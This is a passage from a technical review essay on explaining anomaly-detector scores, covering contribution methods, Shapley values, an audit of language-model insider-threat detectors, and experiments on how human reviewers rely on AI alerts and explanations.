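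A larger fault would not help identify the faulty variable, because it would not change the order of the bars. PCA calculates the errors by multiplying the readings by a fixed matrix. If c̃ᵢⱼ is the matrix's entry for variables i and j, and a fault of size f strikes variable j alone, the squared error of variable i is c̃ᵢⱼ²f², so every bar grows in proportion to f².

The same thing happens in real data. In one of Takeishi's 957 trials on car specifications, the altered feature was the car's weight, but the largest error was on engine size. Over all the trials, Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than raw errors did. *ACE*, a 2019 paper on security data, reports that its own method recovered the shares of five altered features in simulated office logs better than an autoencoder's raw errors did, but it illustrates this with only two examples.

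### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin (2009), in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, proposed a remedy. For each variable, they ask how far the score would fall if that variable took whatever value makes the score lowest. For the squared error, this amounts to dividing each variable's squared error by its own entry in the matrix:

RBCᵢ = (error of i)² ÷ c̃ᵢᵢ

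If variable j alone is faulty and the others are at their averages, RBCⱼ is c̃ⱼⱼf², and RBCᵢ for any other variable i is c̃ᵢⱼ²f² ÷ c̃ᵢᵢ. For a matrix of this kind, c̃ᵢⱼ² never exceeds c̃ᵢᵢ × c̃ⱼⱼ, so no healthy variable can have a larger RBC than the faulty one.

But it can receive just as much. In the tank, an inflow of 4.5, an outflow of −4.5 or a gauge reading of 0 would each restore the equation, so all three variables get the full 9. This is better than blaming the meters, and it is appropriate because three readings and one equation aren't enough to identify which reading is wrong. Adding a second, working gauge breaks the tie, with the broken gauge getting 43, the working one 34 and each meter about 2.

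In simulations for the 2008 conference version of the paper, Alcala and Qin gave one of six sensors a random fault, 2,000 times. Among the faults that the squared error detected, the faulty sensor had the largest raw error in 78.3% of cases and the largest reconstruction-based contribution in 90.9%. Changing the score helped more than changing how contributions were calculated. When they combined the squared error with Hotelling's T², ordinary contributions to the combined score identified the faulty sensor for 95.3% of the same faults, and reconstruction-based contributions raised this only to 97.9%.

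The guarantee covers only one faulty sensor. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, showed that smearing remains in all three common types of contribution, including the reconstruction-based type, and that none of them guarantees a correct answer when two sensors fail together. In simulations of these double faults, raw squared errors identified the faulty sensors at most 7% of the time. Ranking the sensors by their distance from average did better overall than any of the three. The results also depended on how many PCA directions the engineer chose to keep, a setting that reviewers don't see.

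Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore advise engineers to detect faults using all the variables together but to look for the cause one variable at a time, unless the PCA directions have a clear physical meaning. This is good advice for broken sensors, whose readings are often extreme. It would fail on the day with many files and few hours, when the deviations were only 2 and 1 and the anomaly lay entirely in the mismatch between files and hours.

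### Shapley values can also blame a healthy sensor

Shapley values can also point to the wrong factor. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two correlated sensors, of which only the second was faulty. They flagged a sensor when its Shapley value exceeded a limit chosen to minimise errors. In some cases, the probability of flagging the healthy sensor approached 1 as the fault grew. A test of the healthy sensor's own reading kept that probability fairly small for faults of any size.

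The squared distance from the previous section shows why. With a correlation of 0.9, let the healthy sensor read 0 and the faulty one 3. The healthy sensor alone is worth 0, the faulty one alone 9, and the two together 9 ÷ 0.19 = 47.4. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- healthy sensor: ½ × [0 + (47.4 − 9)] = 19.2
- faulty sensor: ½ × [9 + 47.4] = 28.2

The faulty sensor still ranks first, but the part of the score attributed to the healthy sensor grows with the square of the fault's size and eventually passes any fixed limit. This attribution is correct as an explanation of the score, which is high partly because the healthy sensor did not move when the faulty one did, but the engineer wants to know which sensor to replace.

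### Good detection with poor diagnosis

A detector may find anomalies well but be of little use in locating them. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, recorded 171 measurements a minute from a data-storage system while they deliberately disconnected disks, cut off servers and killed programs. They compared 18 detectors on the resulting 215 recordings, then used three of the best to rank the measurements by their contributions to the anomaly score. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random order.

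The results were worst for disk failures. A single disk failure affected about four of the 171 measurements on average, so a random guess was unlikely to be right. But the test was also harsh, because Stanzione and colleagues labelled only the measurements of the components they had broken, whereas a failed server disturbs measurements across the whole system. A breakdown of the anomaly score that correctly included these knock-on effects would have lost marks. The study is strong evidence that such contributions do not locate root causes, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent how the detector reached its score.

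### One payment, three breakdowns

Even a correct calculation identifies different factors when the reference population changes. The model in the previous section adds 0.01 to the score for every dollar of a payment. If it also adds 2 for a payment from abroad, a foreign payment of $500 scores 7.

| Reference population | Average payment | From abroad | Base | Amount | Foreign origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
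| All customers | $100 | 5% | 1.1 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| Business customers | $450 | 60% | 5.7 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Past frauds | $600 | 80% | 7.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

The amount is the main reason for suspicion in the first row but a reason for reassurance in the last, because most frauds are larger. All three breakdowns are faithful, but each explains why the payment differs from a different reference point, so a reviewer who does not know which comparison the software made cannot interpret the bars. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, a review of such methods, therefore includes the reference point as an input to its Shapley formula, along with the case and the model.

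Psychoula and colleagues replaced a reference population of genuine card payments with one of frauds. The breakdowns stayed fairly stable for simple supervised models, such as logistic regression and a single decision tree, but changed more for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Among the unsupervised detectors, the autoencoder's breakdowns changed less than the isolation forest's. They also point out that fraud has no natural neutral reference, whereas software that explains image classifiers can use an all-black picture.

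*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) proposes choosing a separate reference population for each anomaly, made up of the cases most similar to it. This avoids comparisons with combinations of values that never occur. However, any oddity that the similar cases share will not show up in the breakdown. If thieves make 50 nearly identical payments, comparing one with the other 49 would reveal nothing unusual.

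### When explainers disagree

Different explainers can also give different reasons for the same score from the same model. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) compared three explainers on an online retailer's supervised fraud model, as part of an experiment on fraud analysts' decisions. The three were LIME, the tree-based version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, which credits each feature with the change in output it produces along a decision tree's path. Each explainer listed the six most important of 111 features for every transaction.

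SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about three of their top six features (53%). Two random lists of six would share 0.3 features on average, so the explainers' lists clearly reflect something in the model. But nearly half the features an analyst saw would have been different if the retailer had installed the other package.

LIME gave much the same reasons for every transaction. Across the whole experiment, it used only 34 of the 111 features, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. Its most frequent feature appeared in 89.7% of its lists, so that feature does little to explain why one transaction scored higher than another.

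None of this shows which explainer was right, because nobody knows the correct list of features. Psychoula and colleagues tried using the weights of a logistic regression as a reference, since that model is simple enough to read directly. SHAP matched eight of its ten most important features, and LIME matched seven. But the weights describe the model's behaviour over all transactions, while the explanations covered a single one, so a mismatch may not be an error. For one transaction, SHAP's top ten features for the autoencoder and for the isolation forest had only five in common. This may not be an error by SHAP either, because the two detectors may have depended on different features.

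A designer can avoid choosing an explainer by building the breakdown into the detector. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) describes an unsupervised detector that looks for directions in the data along which a case stands out and uses them to assign contributions to the features. On 47 datasets, it was about as accurate as 16 other detectors, and its breakdowns were more accurate and more faithful than those of SHAP and LIME. This approach reduces misreporting of what produced a score, but the score itself can still be bad even when the breakdown is faithful.

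### An audit of insider-threat detectors

An insider threat is an employee who misuses legitimate access, such as by copying confidential files before leaving. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits detectors that use language models to find such employees in CERT, a set of simulated office logs with scripted incidents. The main detector processes each employee's day as text and was trained on days from employees with no recorded misuse. Its anomaly score measures how improbable the day's tokens (words or parts of words) are, on average, under the model.

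Some tokens describe the employee's profile, such as the department and simulated personality traits, along with the calendar. The rest describe behaviour, such as the number of sessions and what happened in them. Because the score is an average over tokens, it splits exactly into two parts:

score = (share of profile tokens × average profile surprise) + (share of behaviour tokens × average behaviour surprise)

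Suppose that 40% of the tokens describe an employee's profile and the rest describe the day's activity. An employee with an unusual profile (1.5) and an ordinary day (0.5) scores 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.90. That employee ranks above a colleague with an ordinary profile (0.5) and an unusual day (1.1), who scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.86.

Angdembay measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incident day scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The usual version pools everyone's days, so 99.53% of its comparisons compared days from different people. Angdembay also compared each insider's incident days only with the same person's normal days, which is closer to what an analyst does when reviewing one employee's alerts.

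| Tokens included in the score | AUROC, all days pooled | AUROC, within each insider |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Scoring workers on their behaviour alone improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The full score had partly reflected workers' profiles, which were almost useless for finding incidents. Breaking the score into behaviour and profile parts described it accurately and immediately exposed this flaw. This method requires no Shapley values or reference population.

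Dropping the profile from the score does not remove its influence. When Angdembay paired a day's behaviour with another employee's profile, the detector's surprise score for that behaviour rose by 0.15 units per token. The same swap barely changed the score from the language model before it was trained on the logs, so the detector had apparently learned what to expect from people with a given profile. That can be legitimate, since a night-shift worker should log in at night, but a bar labelled "behaviour" would still depend partly on the employee's profile.

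### Reasons inside the model

The second half of the audit examined a more ambitious kind of explanation. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network unrelated to the anomaly detectors of that name, rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called internal features. The five features most active on incident days, relative to a reference population, serve as the explanation of the detector's alerts. This heightened activity does not by itself show that the features are signs of insider behaviour.

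In an exploratory analysis of five insiders, much of the list of top five features changed when Angdembay changed the reference population or gave every insider equal weight. The original five features were active on only 14 of the 73 incident days held out for testing, and all 14 belonged to two insiders. The equal-weight list covered 39 days and all five insiders, but a single insider supplied at least 78% of the difference that had put those features on the list. In the larger dataset, one employee accounted for 83% of the activity of one of the five chosen features among the insiders used for selection. Such a feature may identify a person rather than a kind of misconduct.

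Angdembay then removed the five chosen features inside the model to see whether they mattered. The detector's predictions of behaviour on incident days became worse, and removing five other active features did not have the same effect, so the detector did rely on the chosen five. But it relied on them no more on incident days than on matched normal days, so the label "insider" was unsupported.

Any edit inside a model may disturb it, so a removal test needs a control, an edit that resembles the removal but leaves the chosen features intact. Angdembay picked the most similar edit available, and similarity depends on how much weight each artificial neuron receives. The audit's main contribution is a measure of how far these weights must move before the difference between removal and control disappears. Angdembay calls it the tipping radius:

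r* = 2|θ| ÷ ‖c‖₁

Here θ is the difference in effect between the removal and the control, and ‖c‖₁ adds up how strongly θ responds to each neuron's weight. A small radius means the verdict is fragile. The two standard ways of setting the weights are to count all neurons equally and to adjust for their typical activity. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between these two settings. Moving the weights by the radius in the worst direction removed at least 58% of the difference in effect, and often all of it.

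Random changes of the same size, or switching from one standard to the other, mostly left the difference intact. An auditor who chose a standard in good faith would probably have reached a stable verdict, but one who knew the outcome could have chosen weights to reverse it, so Angdembay recommends fixing the weights in advance. The result is also less general than a reader might assume from 33 out of 34. Only eight of the runs used trained detectors, where the effects were often too small to measure. The others used general-purpose models applied to logs or web text. With another way of measuring distance, the change needed for a reversal was sometimes larger than the gap between the two standards.

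Angdembay did not study analysts, and the incidents in the main dataset were scripted. The audit is good evidence that an explanation can depend on choices its reader never sees, but it does not show whether disclosing those choices would change anyone's decision.

### Simulated analysts

Most of these tests check whether a breakdown names the right factor. Siddiqui and colleagues instead measured how quickly their sequential explanations, which reveal features one at a time, would let someone recognise a real anomaly. They simulated the analyst with a set of random forests trained on the true answers, with one forest for each possible combination of revealed features. After each new feature, the simulated analyst estimated the probability that the case was normal. The anomaly counted as recognised when this probability fell below a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

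Siddiqui and colleagues ran this test on more than 10,000 small benchmarks made from seven public datasets. All their methods beat a random order of features, often by a wide margin. On a separate set of network intrusions with 41 features, the marginal methods, which show the least likely values first, needed little more than one feature on average.

On three of the seven datasets, even the best method needed clearly more features than the minimum possible. Either the explanations were poor, or what the detector scored as unusual did not match what made the cases truly anomalous. To find out which, Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, so that the explainer and the analyst worked from the same model. The sequential marginal method then came very close to the minimum on all but one dataset. Most of the shortfall had therefore come from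 the detector, and a better explainer could not have removed it.

The simulated analyst had learned from the true answers, never grew tired and had no tendency to believe or disbelieve the system. It also saw only real anomalies. In the earlier queue of 109 alerts, it would have seen only the nine real threats, so the test gives no result for the 100 false alarms.

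## Psychological theory on why a breakdown could raise scepticism or trust

Unlike simulated analysts, human reviewers get tired and form opinions of the system. Psychologists disagree about why reviewers accept its wrong outputs, and their theories differ on whether a breakdown of the score would help.

An employee at a conference in Lisbon logs in from the hotel late at night. The login is harmless, but it gets an anomaly score of 14. The breakdown accurately shows how the factors add up to that score, listing "unusual country, +9", "unusual hour, +4" and "new network, +1". Theories that predict more trust and those that predict more scepticism differ on whether this breakdown would make a reviewer more likely to confirm the alert than the score alone would.

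### Automation bias and attention

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as an analyst would by overlooking an attack with a low score. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as an analyst would by confirming the Lisbon alert. Breakdowns usually accompany alerts, so they can do little to help analysts catch attacks that never raised one.

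Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link automation bias to complacency, the habit of monitoring a machine too little, by explaining both in terms of attention. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. They report that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

A reviewer with a hundred more alerts to read is in that position, so on this theory they may glance at the longest bar and stop. That could help, because the country is the right thing to ask about. But the bars could also narrow the search. If a real thief had set the mailbox to forward all messages elsewhere, and the detector had no input for forwarding rules, a reviewer who looked only at the listed factors would miss the best evidence, which would be an omission error inside an alert.

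Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency is often a natural but wrong explanation for errors. In their view, errors can result from complex reasoning under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the operator's skills and the tool's design. If the last five alerts about night-time logins from new countries were all thefts, a reviewer who confirms the Lisbon alert for that reason has made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that some researchers blame interfaces that make acceptance effortless, or organisations that treat the system as an authority. Any of these causes could produce the same wrong confirmation, so counting cases of overreliance does not identify the cause.

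### Experts who change a correct answer

In a 2012 review of healthcare studies, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by the strict test from the first section, which counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found rates between 6% and 11% in various medical fields. The review also listed possible influences, including inexperience, overconfidence, mental load and trust in the system, but later research has not settled when each one matters.

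Rosbach and colleagues applied this measure to 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI system's prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

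In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. This made a right answer wrong in 38 cases (7% of all assisted estimates) and a wrong answer right in 29. Crossing the line to agree with the AI therefore made slightly more answers wrong than right, even though the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

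The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among estimates for which the AI was wrong must be higher. But nobody repeated the images without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have occurred because people are often inconsistent when they estimate the same difficult image twice.

The experiment also measured anchoring, the pull that an initial piece of information has on later judgments. Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation to the assisted estimates:

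final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

If a pathologist first said 20% and the AI then predicted 40%, the two weighted terms add up to 28.6%, which is on the other side of the line. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes both with and without time pressure, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

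A positive weight is not necessarily a bias, since Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational if the adviser is well-meaning and independent. The stronger evidence of anchoring is that the AI still influenced participants when its prediction was worse than their own estimate. It influenced them less than when its prediction was better, so they could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent.

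For the Lisbon alert, anchoring suggests that a reviewer who sees the 14 first will start from "suspicious" and adjust too little. The experiment does not show whether bars would strengthen or weaken this effect. Its AI predicted a percentage, not an anomaly score or a supervised risk score, and every prediction came with example images and marked cells as explanations.

Wrong advice can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced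 radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Right suggestions probably helped too, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. But the experiment suggests that a tool with a good early record can mislead even experts.

### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reject the idea that overreliance is inevitable. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. A simplified version of the rule is that people check when:

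chance that the output is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong output > effort of checking

Suppose that 20% of outputs are wrong and that repairing the damage from accepting a wrong one takes 30 minutes. Accepting an output unchecked then loses an average of 6 minutes, so a two-minute check is worthwhile but a ten-minute check is not. An explanation reduces overreliance if it shortens checking enough to make it worthwhile.

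Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 online participants in five studies. Participants solved mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, and participants practised with feedback first, so they could learn that it made mistakes. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

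| Change | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path to a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted path to a large maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Writing the path as "left, up, right…" instead of highlighting it | Rose to about the level without an explanation |
| Changing the path's colour after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
| Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

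In small mazes, people could find the exit about as easily as they could check the path. In large ones, following a coloured line was far easier than searching, but translating a list of directions into moves was tedious. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer for one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. So people gave up more credits for the explanations that saved them more effort.

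The highlighted path also raised the share of correct answers in large mazes, which suggests that people were rejecting the wrong suggestions in particular. If they had reduced their overreliance by distrusting every suggestion, accuracy would probably have fallen, because four out of five suggestions were right.

The fall to zero is based on only 15 people, each of whom saw three wrong suggestions in the main phase. The explanations were also ideal, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. A breakdown has no equivalent of the wall. The Lisbon bars are calculated correctly from true facts, and nothing in them looks wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley-based explanations do not necessarily reveal whether a prediction is true.

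Designers can also make relying on the system take more effort, for instance through cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept the system's answer.

### Explanations that prove the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stricter claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It compares useful explanations to certificates in computer science. Deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no linked points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A highlighted path through a maze also makes an answer easy to check, as does a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question.

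Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Teams achieved this in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, teams also achieved it when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Eighteen of the 29 results involved feature importance, the family of explanations that includes breakdowns, and Fok and Weld judged that none of these allowed verification.

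The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known and may have been more inclined to see verification where an experiment had succeeded. The tasks also differed, since a person can check the answer to a maze or a factual question on the spot but cannot check today whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation could also reduce overreliance without achieving complementary performance, which is a demanding standard.

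The theory also conflicts with a common goal of explanation research, which is faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to individual decisions, since a perfectly accurate account of that reasoning may not show whether the answer is right. They make an exception for explanations that reveal an obvious mismatch between how the model reached its answer and how it should have, as the long bar for a rare job title did in the previous section.

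### What the Lisbon reviewer can check

A bar labelled "Unusual country, +9" shows the reviewer where to look but not whether the employee was travelling. The reviewer would have to learn that from a travel booking, a calendar or the employee. The bar therefore fails Fok and Weld's standard, but it may still help by the cost-benefit standard, because the reviewer can start with the travel records instead of checking the device, the hour and the network first.

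Finding the booking explains the country and removes one reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the employee made the login. Similarly, Fok and Weld point out that a path through a wall does not prove that the maze has no legal path. A reviewer might subtract the 9 and ask whether the remaining 5 would have raised an alert, which is legitimate here because the score is a sum.

Subtracting a factor's share from the anomaly score can be badly misleading when the shares are Shapley values. On the earlier day with many files and few hours, the Mahalanobis score was 45.3 and the files' share was 24.1. If the reviewer learns that a software update opened the extra files and subtracts their share, 21.2 remains. But the detector would have given that day a score of only 5.3 if the number of files had been average. The bars would therefore make the reviewer think that four times as much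 suspicion remained as the detector would report.

The cost-benefit theory also predicts different behaviour in alert queues than in mazes. The maze AI was usually right, so the effortless choice was to agree with it. Only nine of the 109 alerts in the earlier queue were real, so the effortless choice there is to dismiss every alert. A reviewer who does this will correctly dismiss the Lisbon alert, but only by luck.

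Suppose that a full check takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer. As 8.3% of the alerts are real, checking is worthwhile only if missing a real threat is worse than losing 10 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 120 minutes of work. If the bars reduce the check to four minutes, the threshold falls to 48 minutes. A missed attack does far more harm to an organisation than losing either amount of time, but a tired analyst may not weigh it that way. In such a queue, faster checking would mainly stop analysts from dismissing real threats unread. Experiments that measure only overreliance can easily miss this benefit.

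### Plausible reasons and a show of transparency

People may also skip the check because the reasons sound right. Fok and Weld describe how feature importance can reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A foreign login late at night matches most people's idea of a stolen password, so the reviewer takes it as proof, although thousands of business trips produce the same bars. By contrast, a real theft that the detector flagged for "rare browser version, +9" might look like a technical glitch.

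This theory predicts that reviewers will more readily accept alerts with more intuitive reasons, whether or not the alerts are right. The effect on errors depends on how much more often intuitive reasons accompany real threats than false alarms. Suppose they accompany 80% of the real threats in the queue and 40% of the false alarms. A reviewer who accepts exactly the alerts with intuitive reasons would accept about seven real threats and 40 false alarms. About 15% of the accepted alerts would be real, compared with 8% of the queue. If intuitive reasons were equally common in both groups, the accepted alerts would be no more likely to be real than the rest of the queue. This is a real risk with anomaly detectors, because every alert, true or false, flags something unusual.

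Fok and Weld add that when the reasons contradict people's intuitions, people may explain the difference away. This is believable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both matching and mismatching reasons can lead people to accept an alert. A fair test would need to specify in advance which mismatches should make people reject one.

Perhaps the mere presence of the bars makes the system look open and competent, and their content hardly matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. They compare this result with a 1978 study in which people complied more often with a request to use a photocopier when the request included an empty reason, "because I have to make copies".

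If this is right, the Lisbon reviewer would become more willing to confirm the alert even if the software had shuffled the numbers among the bars. The maze studies provide some evidence against it. Few people wanted to follow the written directions, so the directions should have served only as a show of transparency. Yet overreliance was no higher with them than with the AI's suggestion alone. However, a neat bar chart may impress people more than a long list of directions, and trust in a recommender system is an attitude, which need not lead to overreliance.

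### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

The theories disagree about two quantities, discrimination (d′) and the general willingness to accept (c, negative for a lean towards acceptance), so a test has to measure both. The signal detection formulas from the first section calculate them from the shares of correct outputs (H) and wrong outputs (F) that a reviewer accepts. The table gives invented results for reviewers who see only the score and for two possible effects of adding a breakdown. The last two columns apply the same behaviour to a system that is right 80% of the time, like the maze AI, and to the queue with nine real threats in 109 alerts.

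| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, 80% right | Accuracy, alert queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Breakdown makes people accept more | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77% | 53% |
| Breakdown helps people discriminate | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

In the middle row, reviewers are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and they accept many more wrong ones. Their accuracy still rises from 69% to 77% when the system is usually right, because most of the extra outputs they accept are right. If an experiment reported only accuracy, the breakdown would look like a success. If a security team installed it because of that result, accuracy in the alert queue would fall from 69% to 53%.

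Explanations that only appear transparent should produce the result in the middle row, and explanations that make checking easier should produce something like the result in the bottom row. Plausible reasons could produce either result, depending on how closely they match real threats.

Many experiments do not report enough to distinguish these outcomes. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance. Overreliance gives F, but calculating d′ also requires H, which is 100% minus underreliance. Small experiments are also harder to analyse when nobody makes a particular error. F was 0% with the recoloured maze paths, which makes d′ infinite, so researchers would have to adjust F slightly to get a finite value.

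## Experiments in which people review alerts with and without factor contributions

Researchers have to compare reviewers who see a factor breakdown with reviewers who see only the score to learn how the breakdown affects people's ability to tell correct alerts from false ones and their general willingness to accept alerts. Few have done this. The three best-documented experiments all tested explanations of risk scores from supervised models. The participants in one were mostly students, and the other two used the same three professional fraud analysts.

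### Students judging whether alerts are correct

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP breakdowns help people tell correct alerts from wrong ones. Their 159 participants had basic knowledge of machine learning.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed alerts from a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each alert was a person the model predicted earned more than that, and the student decided whether the model was right. The screen showed five facts about the person, the model's confidence score and its average score. The students judged ten people from this information, and judged each one again with a SHAP breakdown added.

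Students were right 59% of the time without the breakdown and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Because failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than their chosen margin of five percentage points. Mental effort hardly changed either, with students rating it 4.7 on average without breakdowns and 4.8 with them on a nine-point scale.

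This is good evidence that breakdowns made little difference to accuracy in this task, but the task gave them little chance to help. With only five facts to consider, the students didn't need a breakdown to find the important one. They had also already answered when the breakdown appeared, and some may have been reluctant to change their answers.

Groups of students later explained their decisions in 22 written reports. They cited the person's features most often, followed by the model's confidence score. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying because raw confidence scores often do not match real frequencies. Students took an intuitive breakdown as a sign that the alert was right. When a breakdown was counter-intuitive, they usually adjusted the confidence score in their heads. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's score, and discounted the low score because they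 thought a capital gain should point to a high income. Designers hope for this kind of reasoning, but overall accuracy barely changed.

In the second experiment, 57 people reviewed alerts from a model that used 13 facts about school pupils to predict their results in mathematics. One group saw breakdowns only for the first set of pupils, and the other only for the second set. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy, but this result is much less informative. They estimated that a breakdown multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.6. For someone who is right 60% of the time without a breakdown, that interval corresponds to being right between 42% and 80% of the time with one.

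They had also asked 20 students how much each fact ought to matter, to test whether breakdowns work differently when they agree with intuition. The theory that people accept plausible reasons too readily predicts this difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to support or refute the theory.

The breakdowns seemed to change what people thought about, though they didn't make decisions noticeably better. For one pupil, the number of absences had a large contribution, and 11 of the 29 participants who saw the breakdown mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts for five of the 14 pupils, and no case in which a breakdown made people overlook a fact that others had used. They picked out these shifts after comparing many words, so some may be coincidence.

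### Fraud analysts in a queue that was half fraud

Jesus and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter as part of an experiment with three professional analysts. An online retailer's supervised model automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and analysts decide on the uncertain ones. The three analysts first reviewed payments with only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and six factor contributions from one of the explainers.

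| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 s |

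The score appeared to make analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the evidence for both claims is weak. Jesus and colleagues used a lenient significance level of 10%, at which one in ten comparisons would pass by chance if nothing had any effect. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 51% passed with a p-value of 0.08. The recovery to between 57% and 60% was not significant even at this level, so the experiment did not establish that explanations are better than the score alone.

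The queue was also artificial, because Jesus and colleagues had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent. Guessing would be right half the time in such a queue, and analysts who saw the score did little better. In every condition, analysts approved roughly three quarters of the payments or more. That approval rate would suit an ordinary queue, but here it guaranteed that they would miss many frauds.

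### The same analysts with a realistic share of fraud

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, reran the experiment with the same three analysts, giving each of them payments they had not reviewed before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's actual review queue. Each condition had 500 payments, and analysts could escalate a doubtful one to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

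The main measure was the money that wrong decisions cost:

share of revenue lost = cost of all wrong decisions ÷ revenue if every decision were right

If an analyst approves a fraudulent $100 payment, the measure counts a loss of $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. If the analyst declines a legitimate $100 payment, the average loss is $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose later purchases would be worth $300. A missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongly declined payment of the same size.

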